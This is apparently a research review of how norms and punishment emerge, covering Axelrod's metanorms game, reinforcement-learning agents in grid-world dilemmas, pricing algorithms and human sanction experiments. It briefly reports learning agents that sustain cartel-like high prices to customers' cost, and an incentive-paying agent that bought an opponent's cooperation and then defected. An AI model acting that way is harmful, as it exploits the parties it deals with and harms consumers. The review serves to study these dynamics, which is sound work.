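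This explains why the norm collapsed sooner when Galan and Izquierdo lowered the mutation rate. At Axelrod's rate of 0.01 per digit, there is more than one mutation per generation, and the resulting defectors keep exposing agents that don't punish. At 0.001, a mutation occurs about once every eight generations, so vengefulness can drift undisturbed for longer. In their runs, the norm collapsed after about 25,000 generations at the lower rate, compared with about 300,000 at Axelrod's.

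The rule for choosing parents matters for a similar reason. Galan and Izquierdo tried three alternatives to Axelrod's rule that also favour successful agents. The first drew two agents at random and copied the one with the higher payoff. The second made each agent's chance of being a parent proportional to its payoff above the minimum. The third made two copies of every agent with an average or higher payoff. All three add more random variation per generation than Axelrod's rule, and the norm left its stable state more easily. Under the first, the long-run probability of collapse was close to one.

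Galan and Izquierdo also objected to the size of the metanorm payoffs. In one round, an agent can gain at most 3 by defecting, but it can lose up to 171 in punishment for it and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. People who grumble at a latecomer to a meeting seldom grumble as much at colleagues who let it pass. When Galan and Izquierdo divided both the cost and the severity of metapunishment by ten, the norm collapsed quickly and stayed collapsed. As the table shows, punishing would then benefit an agent only if agents defected about six times as often as they do in a fully vengeful population.

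When the temptation to defect was raised from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all of 1,000 runs over 200,000 generations. A milder punishment for defecting had much the same effect. In both cases more agents try defecting, so those who ignore defections are caught more often and vengefulness stays high. In a population with a boldness of 0 and equal vengefulness throughout, a newcomer with a boldness of 1/7 earns more than the others only once vengefulness has fallen below about 0.36 if the temptation is 3. If the temptation is 10, the newcomer does so below about 0.92, when nearly everyone still punishes and can correct the few who don't. A group may thus find it easier to keep enforcing a rule that members are often tempted to break than one they hardly ever think of breaking.

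Galan and Izquierdo's result depended on a detail that Axelrod had left open. When all agents have the same payoff, the standard deviation is zero, so every payoff equals the average plus one standard deviation and the rule gives each agent two copies. Galan and Izquierdo made all 40 copies and deleted half at random, and warned that another choice could change the long-term results. Mahmoud and colleagues instead copied each agent once, and the norm collapsed in only 128 of their 1,000 runs of a million generations each. Random deletion can change average vengefulness a good deal in one generation. In an example from Mahmoud and colleagues, it fell from 0.71 to 0.55 although nobody had defected. Copying each agent once removes this source of drift.

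The effect of mutation also became less clear. Mahmoud and colleagues saw no runs collapse at a mutation rate of 0.0001, 40 per cent collapse at 0.001, and a peak of 80 per cent near 0.005, but they ran only ten simulations at each rate. The two replications' rates may not be comparable either. Galan and Izquierdo let every digit flip with the stated probability, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues describe flipping a single digit in that share of copies, which makes mutations several times rarer at the same nominal rate.

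### Separating the two kinds of vengefulness

Axelrod's link between punishing and metapunishing is a strong assumption because it rules out agents that punish defectors but leave metapunishment to others. In *The evolution of metanorms*, Prietula and Conway (2009) removed the link by giving agents a third trait, metavengeance, which evolved independently. In 100 runs of 1,000 generations each, the norm still emerged, and boldness, vengefulness and the number of defections did not differ significantly from those in the linked version. Metavengeance settled about 40 per cent lower than vengefulness. Prietula and Conway concluded that the link is unnecessary and that separate traits let a group enforce its norm with less effort.

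These results call for caution for two reasons. First, a thousand generations is ten times as long as Axelrod's runs but far shorter than the time in which Galan and Izquierdo saw the norm collapse, and they expected an unlinked norm to give way eventually to second-order free-riding. Second, the lower metavengeance may be due to drift rather than to agents evolving to limit metapunishment. A trait that doesn't affect payoffs drifts around the middle of its scale, and if vengefulness was near the top, 40 per cent less is close to the middle. The agents may hardly ever have needed to metapunish, in which case selection was not maintaining metavengeance.

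Prietula and Conway also replicated Axelrod's version of the game with two unequal groups, a strong one of 20 members and a weak one of ten. Defecting hurt only the other group, whose members could punish it, while metapunishment took place within each group. Punishment by a strong agent lowered the defector's payoff by 9, and punishment by a weak agent lowered it by 3. With linked traits, metanorms reduced defection somewhat, but neither group established a norm by Prietula and Conway's standard, an average boldness below half the scale. With separate traits, boldness fell to 1.6 out of 7 in the weak group but did not change in the strong group. The strong group punished the weak one more and kept defecting, so metanorms helped its members act together to enforce a rule they did not follow themselves.

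### What agents can see and whom they copy

Axelrod's program compares all the agents' payoffs and replaces the unsuccessful agents. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems*, point out that this is impossible in a file-sharing network or an electronic market, where no one controls all the agents and their payoffs are private. They first let agents stay in place and copy better strategies. When every agent copied the single best one, the norm held for 100 rounds of copying but collapsed over a million. The best agent is often one that kept a higher payoff by not punishing and happened to escape metapunishment, so the others copy a strategy that succeeded by luck. When each agent copied a randomly chosen agent with an above-average payoff, the norm held in every run, even over a million rounds.

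In Axelrod's game, an agent can metapunish another for ignoring a defection even if it did not see the defection. Mahmoud and colleagues then allowed metapunishment only by agents that had seen the original defection, and the norm again tended to collapse. The expected payoffs may explain this. If the metapunisher's sighting of the defection is a separate chance event, metapunishment needs three sightings instead of two, and the threat is proportional to the fourth power of boldness. With Axelrod's payoffs, punishing is then worthwhile only above a boldness of about 0.14, nearly six times the level at which agents settle.

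Copying still requires agents to know each other's strategies, so Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which each agent adjusts its boldness and vengefulness from its own experience. The stable norm at a boldness of 4/169, however, depends on agents spreading by scoring higher than others. An agent that responded only to its own payoff would stop at a boldness of 3/171, or 0.0175, but punishing raises its payoff only when others' boldness is above 0.0185. Although this gap is small, it means Axelrod's payoffs do not give purely self-regarding learners a stable norm, even with metanorms.

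*Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks* (Galán, Łatek and Rizi, 2011) placed 50 agents on each of 6,000 networks and ran the game for 50,000 generations. A defection harmed everybody, but only the defector's neighbours could see and punish it. A metapunisher had to be linked to both the defector and the agent that had ignored the defection. Agents copied their neighbours. Nearly all the time, the norm was either established or collapsed, and the shape of the network largely determined which.

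More neighbours made the norm more likely to collapse, and more triangles (three agents all linked to one another) made collapse less likely. Each neighbour is another potential defector whom an agent may have to punish at a loss to itself, while each triangle adds a witness who can see when the agent fails to punish. The same number of neighbours therefore sustains a metanorm better when they are linked to one another. Some sparse networks kept the norm even though the simplified mathematics predicted collapse, which Galán and colleagues attribute partly to small clusters that happened to be denser than the rest. *Establishing Norms with Metanorms over Interaction Topologies* (2017) also studies a modified metanorms game on networks, on the grounds that earlier work on norms in networks had only two agents in each encounter.

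Another limitation is that Axelrod's agents do not represent the norm. Their traits apply only to two acts built into the program, defecting and failing to punish. *Generalising Axelrod's Metanorms Game* (2023) writes the norms out explicitly. Its agents use the event calculus, a logic for working out what follows from a sequence of events, to track which expectations each possible action would create, fulfil or violate, and they compare the alternatives before choosing. They can then carry their boldness and vengefulness from one situation to another with different norms. The paper illustrates this with Axelrod's game and a social dilemma from behavioural research. Carrying the traits over may help with drift, since an agent whose vengefulness goes untested under one norm may have it tested under another.

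### How much of Axelrod's claim survives

Axelrod's negative result has held up well. When punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff and agents who avoid punishing face no penalty, norms collapse in nearly all long runs that include mutation. His metanorm reliably establishes norms from random starting conditions and can preserve them for thousands of generations. Whether it preserves them for longer depends on details he chose with little justification, such as the severity of metapunishment and the way agents copy each other.

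Galan and Izquierdo note that the model does not define how long a generation lasts. If people revised their habits once a week, 300,000 generations would take about 5,800 years, and a collapse that slow would hardly matter. Software agents that completed a generation every second would reach 300,000 in three and a half days.

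## How reinforcement learners come to punish, or fail to

A reinforcement learner takes up punishment only if punishing raises its own reward and its learning rule can attribute the increase to punishing. Often punishing would increase its reward in the long run, but the learner has no way to discover this.

### Why punishment gets no credit

Suppose an agent can pay *k* to punish a defector, and gains *b* in every later round in which that defector contributes. If *T* rounds remain, and this one punishment raises the defector's chance of contributing by Δ in each of them, then

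return from punishing − return from not punishing = −*k* + Δ × *b* × *T*.

In the running example, *k* is 5 tokens and *b* is 8, so with ten rounds left, punishing pays if Δ is more than 1/16. A person who has just lost 15 tokens may well reform that readily, but a learning agent changes more slowly. Suppose the defector moves its estimates a tenth of the way towards each new reward, and begins with correct estimates of 44 for defecting and 32 for contributing. When it receives five punishment points, it earns 29. Its estimate for defecting falls to 42.5, then to 41.15, and drops below 32 only after 16 punishments in a row. By then the punisher has spent 80 tokens and needs ten rounds of full cooperation to earn them back, while the other contributors have spent nothing on punishment.

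The punisher's estimated value of punishing falls below that of not punishing long before the 16th round, because it earns 19 tokens when it punishes and 24 when it doesn't. If the defector did reform, every action, including doing nothing, would earn the punisher eight more tokens, and it would credit the increase to whatever it was doing at the time. An independent learner treats the other agents as part of its environment, so it cannot tell that its punishing caused the improvement.

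*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the same difficulty for rewards that agents give each other. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises an agent's reward within one episode (one play of the game from start to finish), but a reward given to another agent changes that agent's behaviour only after many updates, usually spread over several episodes.

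Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, worked out the size of the disadvantage for agents that learn by policy gradient, a method that raises the probability of actions in proportion to how much they improve the reward. In a one-round public goods game, the push towards contributing and punishing, minus the push towards contributing only, equals

−*k* × (the sum of the other agents' probabilities of defecting).

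In evolutionary models, punishers never do better than contributors who don't punish. In one example with ten agents, a cost of 0.35 and a fine of 2, every starting point led to an uncooperative population. When punishers also fined contributors who didn't punish, populations that started with enough punishers reached stable cooperation.

The reward an agent gives up to punish makes the problem worse, but learners can fail even when helping takes nothing from them. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, gave two agents a door each and one key between them. Opening a door earned its owner a small reward, and opening both earned each agent a larger one. An agent that had used the key only had to drop it, at no loss to itself. Yet every algorithm they tried, including several that train agents as a team, won the joint reward less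 often than agents acting at random. Independent policy-gradient learners did better than random once their input included their own last action, and correcting for the other agent's learning made their success more reliable. So a delayed reward that depends on another agent's behaviour is enough to make most learners fail.

### Removing and fining in grid worlds

Researchers usually study punishment among reinforcement learners in grid worlds, simple video games in which agents move around a map. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put 12 agents in a field of apples. Apples grew back faster when more uncollected ones were nearby, and a patch picked bare stayed bare for the rest of the episode. Each agent could fire a beam that removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 of the episode's 1,000 steps.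 Neither agent lost points, so the shooter lost only the time it spent aiming.

The agents went through three phases. For about 900 episodes they learned to find apples and not to use the beam, since it brought them nothing. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the field early in each episode and collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. From about episode 1,500 they learned that hitting a rival with the beam leaves more apples for the shooter. They fired more and more, and because part of the population was always out of the game, the field recovered and the total harvest rose slightly above its original level.

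The agents fired at competitors whether or not those had taken too much, so they weren't enforcing a norm against overharvesting. The credit problem did not arise, because the shooter got the extra apples at once and for itself, even if the target didn't change its behavior. When Perolat and colleagues let only one agent use the beam, it drove the others out of a territory and harvested there sustainably, while they ruined most of the remaining field. *Gossip Agents* (2026) likewise describes the result as sustainability through excluding competitors rather than through restraint.

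Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replaced removal with a fine. A hit took 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target, and an apple was worth 1. Five agents played each of two games. Harvest is the apple field. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns the cleaner nothing. Ordinary learners failed in both games, although the target lost 50 times as much as the shooter, compared with three times as much in the human experiments.

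Hughes and colleagues then made agents "envious" by reducing each one's reward in proportion to how far the others' recent takings exceeded its own. At the penalty strength that worked best, an agent lost 1.25 points on every step for each apple by which a rival was ahead, so a rival ten apples ahead reduced its reward by 12.5 points per step. Fining the rival immediately removed the lead, and with it the penalty.

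One envious agent in five was enough to police Harvest. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy, the policing disappeared, which supports their explanation that envy works by rewarding punishment at the moment of the offence. The envious agent therefore never has to discover that fines preserve the apples. However, each fine destroyed as much reward as 51 apples, and the group lost much of what it had saved.

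Envy did not help in Cleanup. An agent that avoids fines in Harvest by staying away from the apples is already cooperating, but a fine in Cleanup doesn't lead its target to clean the river. "Guilt", a loss of reward for being ahead of others, did help in Cleanup, but most of the group had to have it because free riders could exploit a guilty minority.

The settings that Hughes and colleagues list include the 1-point charge to the punisher, though Dong and colleagues later described punishment in this study as free to the punisher. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) still uses the same beam, with the 50-point fine and the 1-point charge.

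### Accounting for how others learn

Yang and colleagues addressed the credit problem directly, by giving each agent a way to calculate how its incentives change the others. Besides its ordinary behaviour, each agent learns an incentive function that pays other agents for what they do. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and receive both the game's rewards and each other's payments.
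2. Each recipient updates its behaviour in the usual way.
3. The agents play another episode with the updated behaviour.
4. Each payer calculates how its own game reward in the second episode would have changed if it had paid slightly different amounts in the first, and adjusts its payments accordingly, minus their cost.

The fourth step works because the recipient's update is a known formula, so the payer can differentiate through it. The payer estimates the Δ in the comparison above instead of treating it as zero.

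Yang and colleagues tested this on a game in which one agent can leave through a door and gain 10 points if another loses 1 point by pulling a lever, so the best possible total is 9. Agents with the new method came close to that total, while ordinary learners never reached a positive one. Ordinary learners with an extra "give reward" action succeeded in some of the 20 runs and failed in others. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent specialised in cleaning, and the other collected the apples and gave it rewards. Their total approached that of a pair trained centrally to maximise joint reward.

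Payments in these experiments could not be negative, so the agents could reward but not fine each other. The calculation would work just as well for fines, but the experiments don't show how agents would use them, and the way they used rewards is a reason for caution. In a prisoner's dilemma against an ordinary learner, an agent with the new method got its opponent to cooperate by paying it, then defected. In Cleanup, the payer eventually began to reward cleaning shots that missed, probably because its partner had stopped missing and the payer's experience no longer distinguished hits from misses. Vengefulness drifts in Axelrod's populations for much the same reason when nobody defects.

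In the version without shared parameters, an agent must also see the others' observations and rewards to model how they learn. Dong and colleagues found that the method reached cooperation in Cleanup with three agents within two million steps, but did worse in larger groups.

### Pressure to sanction alike

Dong and colleagues' own remedy relies on homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. If agents that make the same choice about contributing are also pressed to make the same choice about punishing, a plain contributor can no longer gain by leaving the punishing to others. In the one-round game, they switched members of the smaller group, whether punishers or plain contributors, to the larger one with a probability of 0.2. Stable cooperation then became possible from a wider range of starting points than when punishers fined non-punishers.

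In the games Harvest and Cleanup, each agent had one network for movement and another for rewarding or fining others. Giving a reward or fine reduced the agent's own reward by a tenth of the amount. A clustering program grouped the agents by what they had done to the shared resource, such as how much waste they had cleaned. Training then penalised each agent's sanctioning network when its sanctions differed from those given by others in its group. This penalty was part of the training objective but not of the agent's reward in the game.

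With it, agents learned stable cooperation in about five million steps. In the five-agent Cleanup game, two agents cleaned and three harvested, and the harvesters rewarded the cleaners. Without it, cooperation rose and collapsed repeatedly, and in Cleanup with five or ten agents the method did worse than every alternative tested. During training, the harvesters also fined agents that stood next to the waste without cleaning it, but by the end they used only rewards.

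The result holds for agents whose designer controls their training. A self-interested agent would gain by dropping the penalty, since it could then benefit from other agents' sanctions without bearing the losses from imposing its own. In the formula for the one-round game, the pressure favours punishing only if punishers outnumber plain contributors, and if punishers are rarer it speeds their disappearance.

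### Reputation as payment

People who punish offenders may gain a good reputation and so attract better partners, which could make punishing worthwhile without changing what agents want. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested whether learning agents would discover this. Five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in episodes of ten rounds, and each could have separate networks for choosing a partner, playing and punishing. Punishing a defector raised an agent's public reputation by two points, and punishing a cooperator lowered it by three. Agents punished their partners in some populations, strangers in others, and both in others still. Dasgupta and Musolesi ran each arrangement with and without partner choice.

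Two schemes for rewarding punishment gave opposite results. Under both, an agent lost 10 units when it punished a defector. It got 7 back under the first scheme, a net loss of 3, and 12 back under the second, a net gain of 2.

| Net effect of punishing a defector | Did agents learn to punish? | Did populations come to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| −3, plus reputation | No, in any arrangement | No |
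| +2, plus reputation | Yes, in every arrangement | Yes |

Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that reputation and partner choice are not enough to overcome second-order free-riding among such learners. This may be because agents chose partners only once per episode. An agent that earned a reputation by punishing could not get a better partner until the next episode, and then only if other agents had learned to look for that reputation. The reward from reputation therefore has the same weakness as the benefit it was meant to replace, because it arrives late and depends on what other agents have learned.

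The paper's best-known findings all come from the second scheme. Populations that punished strangers cooperated more than those that punished their own partners, and populations that did both cooperated most and soonest. But populations that punished only their own partners earned the highest total reward, because the others kept giving up reward to punish cooperators. These comparisons can help in choosing a form of enforcement when the environment rewards the punisher, but they don't show that agents will enforce a rule when doing so lowers their own reward.

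### Building in the willingness

A later study supports the early finding that a punishment action alone achieves little. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) added such an action to four existing learning methods and tested them in four grid-world dilemmas. Most of the agents never learned to punish effectively. One method reached cooperation in three of the games, but it works by making agents share in each other's rewards. It did worse than plain independent learners in the fourth game, where some agents can pick berries that permanently reduce the value of everyone else's.

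In a game where two agents collect coins and harm each other by taking the wrong colour, agents that received a bonus for punishing in line with the group ended up punishing every action. They earned bonuses and stopped collecting coins.

In Tang and colleagues' own method, a network first learns which of another agent's actions most reduce the observer's reward. A fixed rule then punishes those actions, more heavily for worse ones, and less often if earlier punishments have not reduced them. The punisher loses as much reward as it takes away, a much worse ratio than with the 50-point beam. The method performed best in all four games. When Tang and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random one, the group's total fell from 24.6 to almost nothing in the coin game and from 439 to 61 in the berry game.

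In some studies, agents learn whom to punish and how to avoid punishment, but they never decide whether punishing is worth the lost reward, because a built-in rule makes them punish. Avoiding punishment is easy to learn. In a five-agent public goods game where a contribution of 1 is tripled and shared, agents do better by contributing once each of the other four would fine them more than 0.1 for not doing so. Other studies build in even more. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024), cooperators punish defectors with a preset probability, and in *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026), defectors lose reward for each cooperating neighbour, while no agent gives up reward to punish them. Such studies can show how punishment affects learners, but not how learners come to punish.

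### Punishment between two firms

The best-known claim that learners discover punishment for themselves comes from economics. Two simulated firms repeatedly set prices, and both earn more if both keep prices high, though each gains by undercutting the other. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues reported that simple learners came to charge high prices, and that if one firm was made to cut its price, the other cut too before both returned to the old level. They read this as punishment. (The norm being enforced is a cartel, which is bad for the customers.)

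The setting is unusually favourable to punishment. With only two firms, no bystander benefits from the punisher's efforts. Cutting prices in reply also wins back customers, so even a firm that maximises only its current profit will match part of a rival's cut. Because the learners base their prices on last round's prices, they can reply in the next round, without waiting for the rival to relearn.

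Two audits from October 2026 reached different conclusions about what these learners have learned. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied a running market, forced one firm to undercut in the copy, and compared the rival's behaviour with and without the undercutting. The rival cut its price 1.3 times as much as the cheater had, which left the cheater worse off. Tran and Yu count this as punishment. In a similar test on simulated traders, the rival did not react and cheating was profitable.

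Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of firms and found the same reply to a one-round price cut. The cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. But in 960 pairs, the rival also cut its price after the other firm *raised* its own. They calculated that the best way to cheat against each trained rival would raise profits by 17.5 per cent on average. Coordination fell by 80 per cent when they paired firms from different training runs.

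The two audits agree on the one-round cut, but differ because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also searched for better ways to cheat. Their stricter test suggests that high prices last partly because the learners never find the profitable deviation. It also casts doubt on weaker evidence of the same type, such as *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, a 2026 study of pairs of trading agents. After one agent was made to deviate, the other sold its holdings faster, which hurt the deviator. A trader that sells faster after any unexpected price movement would produce the same result.

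Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning in the pricing game, each against a different rival. The table shows results from the first training run with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. A price index of 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. A firm that cares only about today's profit would match about 0.41 of a rival's 10 per cent price cut.

| Rival in training | Price index | Share of a rival's cut that the model follows |
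|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| A firm that copies the model's last price | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| A firm that cheats by undercutting | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| The same cheat, but the model ignores future profits | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The model trained against a punisher learned not to cheat, but did not learn to punish. Only the model that trained against a cheater and valued future profits learned to respond to price cuts, and its responses made cheating unprofitable in only four of nine runs. None of the models learned to start a price war, which would have lost them money at first but stopped the cheating, because they rarely tried one. When Tran and Yu forced price wars during training, the models learned to fight them, but in three of four runs they did so only in situations similar to those where price wars had been forced.

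## Learning whom to punish by watching others' sanctions

A driver new to a city can learn which manoeuvres the locals resent by noticing when they honk, at the newcomer or at anybody else. Learning agents can do something similar if they can see each other's punishments. The honking example comes from *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), whose agent, the Classifier Norm Model, learns from a public record of punishments what its group disapproves of. It treats an act as an offence only if the group has tended to punish similar acts.

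### From the record to the reward

The agents play grid-world games and can fire a beam at each other. One hit freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit within 50 steps removes the target from the game for another 25 steps and takes 10 points from it. The shooter loses no points, but firing uses a step it could have spent on something else.

The record gains an entry whenever one agent has another within range and could fire at it. The entry contains both agents' identities, the image the first agent saw just beforehand, and whether it then fired. Not firing counts as approval. Every agent receives every entry, including those for encounters it did not see.

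Each agent trains its own classifier on this record. The classifier is a neural network that takes one of these images and returns a number between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the situation resembles those in which agents fired. Training gives the punishments in each batch the same total weight as the non-punishments, however rare the punishments are. For example, if agents fire in 3 per cent of all encounters and in 4 per cent of encounters with a grey agent, the classifier should return about 0.57 for grey agents. A value above 0.5 means that agents punish in this situation more often than average, even if they usually don't punish.

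The agent's reward for firing then depends on its classifier's output. The table gives the values for the two test games.

| Event | Berry game | Cleaning game |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fires, classifier at 0.5 or above | +0.2 | +1 |
| Agent fires, classifier below 0.5 | −0.4 | −2 |
| Agent does not fire | 0 | 0 |
| Agent eats a berry or an apple | +1 or +2 | +1 |

An agent that gives up an act the others punish gains only by being punished less often. But because the others now punish the same behaviour more consistently, a reinforcement learner can more easily discover which behaviour to avoid.

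### Results in two games

In the berry game, Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share 384 sites that can grow red, green or blue berries. Agents can replant a site in another colour, but this takes time they could spend eating. The chance that a site grows a berry is proportional to the number of berries of its colour, so a field of one colour produces about three times as many berries as an even mixture. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and the other half get 2 for a green one. Agents get 1 point for any other berry.

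The cleaning game is a version of Cleanup with two types of pollution. Apples grow faster the more the agents concentrate on cleaning one type, and cleaning both equally achieves nothing. So in both games, agents have to agree on a job, and enough of them have to do it.

An agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned, and tends to turn grey if it eats without working, so one image is usually enough to identify a free rider. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a child with chocolate on their face, whom an adult can scold without having seen them steal the cookie.

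They compared groups of these agents with groups that used the same learning algorithm without the classifier and the bonus, in 20 runs of the berry game and ten of the cleaning game. With the classifier, the most common colour came to fill more than half of the berry field on average, and agents in the cleaning game concentrated on one type of pollution. The group's total reward was higher in both games, counting losses from punishment but not the bonuses for firing. The improvement came from firing more selectively at agents who were not planting the dominant colour, since the number of shots was about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game.

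Vinitsky and colleagues also tested variants of their design in the cleaning game. In the main version, the classifier stops learning after 50 million steps. When it kept learning, the group's reward rose quickly and then fell, possibly because the classifier forgets how to treat an offence once nobody commits it. Agents that learned only from punishments they had observed themselves did better than agents without a classifier but worse than agents with the full record. Making the bonus and the penalty equal, at 0.9, reduced the group's reward only slightly.

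### What the design settles in advance

Agents earn the bonus the moment they fire, which avoids the delay in reward that keeps ordinary reinforcement learners from punishing. In the cleaning game, a shot that agrees with the classifier is worth as much as an apple. The experiments therefore show what agents can learn to enforce when they are already motivated to punish as their group does, but not how that motivation might arise. Vinitsky and colleagues justify the assumption by citing evidence that people have such a motive.

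Joel Leibo, one of the paper's co-authors, has since criticised this approach with Vezhnevets and other colleagues. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), they object that such models depend on rewards chosen by the modeller, and that small changes in the order of those rewards can change the results dramatically. In their theory, a sanction works mainly as information. People who see or hear about it become less likely to do what was sanctioned, much as a language model's next word depends on the text before it. The theory needs no bonus, but it starts with agents who already know a culture, so it does not explain how agents without one would learn to sanction.

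The other large assumption is a public record, which requires that everyone learns of every punishment and agrees on which events are punishments. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) object in *Normative Modules* that real sanctions are often private, which would leave a classifier with few examples. The test with privately observed punishments suggests that the method still works under these conditions, though less well, at least in a small group whose members meet often.

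Each punishment must also be traceable to the act that provoked it, and the games make this much easier because each agent's colour shows its recent work. The classifier sees only a single still image, so it could not learn a rule about something that leaves no visible trace. In an earlier version of the berry game, agents learned to replant berries rapidly only to avoid looking like free riders. Vinitsky and colleagues then changed the game so that agents turn grey less often as one colour takes over. The record also does not distinguish a punishment from a shot fired to drive a rival away from a berry. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the classifier may first learn a pattern as simple as firing at anyone who might compete for a berry in view.

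### Why groups settle on different norms

Early in training, the agents fire more or less at random, but chance produces small differences in whom they hit. Suppose that in one run they hit blue planters slightly less often than the rest. The classifier turns this difference into a yes-or-no judgment, and the bonus rewards agents for firing accordingly. The next entries in the record then show a larger difference, and the classifier learns it more firmly. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect, and it does not depend on whether the resulting rule is useful.

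No agent in the berry game prefers blue, yet some runs settled on mostly blue fields. If agents eat everything that grows, a field of only red or only green berries brings in an average of 1.5 points per berry, and a blue one brings in 1. An even mixture brings in 1.33 per berry but grows only a third as many berries. If a red field's total yield is 100, a blue field's is about 67 and the mixture's is about 30. The blue norm is therefore much better than no norm but much worse than a red or green one. An agent that plants red to change the norm gets punished and makes little difference to the field. Under a red norm, half the agents get twice as many points per berry as the other half.

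Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games the process might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

### Newcomers to an established group

A newcomer has an easier task than agents creating a norm together, because the rule already exists. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that infer rules from what others do and don't do, without needing to see a punishment. The agents assume that everyone follows the same rules while otherwise pursuing their own interests, so an apparent sacrifice is evidence of a rule. Suppose an agent would pick an apple within reach 90 per cent of the time if no rule forbade it, and 5 per cent of the time if one did. Each time somebody leaves such an apple alone, the odds that the rule exists rise 9.5-fold. An observer who initially gave the rule a one in a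 thousand chance of existing would be 89 per cent sure of it after four such cases.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that their agents need orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn from sanctions by trial and error. But the designer has to supply a language for expressing the possible rules, and a motive to comply. The Classifier Norm Model needs no such language, because it learns directly from images.

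Sarkar and colleagues also simplified the task, using a simulated village where chieftains announce which fruit to harvest and villagers criticise anyone who disobeys the chieftain they recognise. A language-model agent with a module for predicting criticism learned which chieftain to follow and picked the right fruit at least 90 per cent of the time. Without the module, the agent often failed, especially in small villages, where there were few people to criticise it. Learning whom the group obeys lets an agent infer more from limited evidence, since one criticism can reveal whose future instructions to follow.

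Without such help, language models learn poorly from seeing others punished. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated cafés, banks and other public places with a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as leaving only by the left door. Anyone who broke the rule got a red cross that everybody could see. After 200 steps, the model had to complete new tasks without breaking the rule. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3 per cent of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44 per cent, but in 90.7 per cent when told the rule, so most of its failures came from not having learned it.

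The models' beliefs about the rule improved most after they had broken it themselves, less after others had, and hardly at all after others had complied. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It watched others break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty and revised its belief only when it was punished itself. Memory may partly explain this, because the model kept a list of the violations it had seen but could look back at everything else for only ten steps. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

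Watching others can also teach newcomers habits that nobody enforces. In Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), *Reading the Room*, a newcomer joined a debate whose members shared their reasoning only with those whose messages followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol. Some members also had habits unrelated to the rule. Newcomers copied these habits too, and those that followed the rule best copied the most. When Wynn and colleagues capped messages at 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, newcomers did not become more selective, and both their answers and their rule-following got much worse. Children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback. Methods that compared accepted messages with refused ones reduced the copying somewhat. The classifier makes the same comparison, and it gives a habit no weight if those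 who have it are punished no more often than those who don't.

### How people learn from sanctions

Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, tested whether people learn a general rule for punishing by watching others. They asked 314 people in Quebec whether they would do nothing, gossip about the offender, avoid them or confront them in response to 17 everyday offences, such as swearing at a daycare centre. Participants then saw how other people had responded to 22 different offences. Each participant saw the same form of punishment in 15 of these cases. Finally, they judged the original 17 offences again.

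People tended to adopt the form of punishment they had seen, even for those 17 offences, which they had never seen anyone punish that way. The estimated probability of choosing gossip rose by 3.4 percentage points among those who had mostly seen gossip, and by about one point in the other two groups. Avoidance rose by 1.4 points among those who had mostly seen avoidance, and confrontation by 0.6 points among those who had mostly seen confrontation. Each of these rises was significantly larger than the rise in only one of the other two groups.

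These effects are small, and at the start participants chose to do nothing in 73 per cent of cases. The situations were also imagined, and 293 of the participants were women. Désilets and colleagues conclude that people learn an abstract rule, but 15 examples of gossip might just have made that option come to mind more easily. The study also tested learning how to punish, whereas the Classifier Norm Model learns whom to punish. Watching others punish did not change participants' overall ratings of how inappropriate the offences were.

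The beam in the berry game comes with no explanation. In *Punish and Voice* (2013), Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues measured how much an explanation adds among people. At a Spanish university, 144 students played a public goods game in fixed groups of four for 30 rounds. In rounds 11 to 20, some groups could fine members, at the usual rate of one token spent for three deducted. Others could send a free message saying "One should contribute X", followed by one of three reasons: that everyone would be better off, that it was the right thing to do, or that there would be consequences otherwise. A third set of groups could do both. The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens.

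| Available in rounds 11–20 | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Message only | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Fine and message | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

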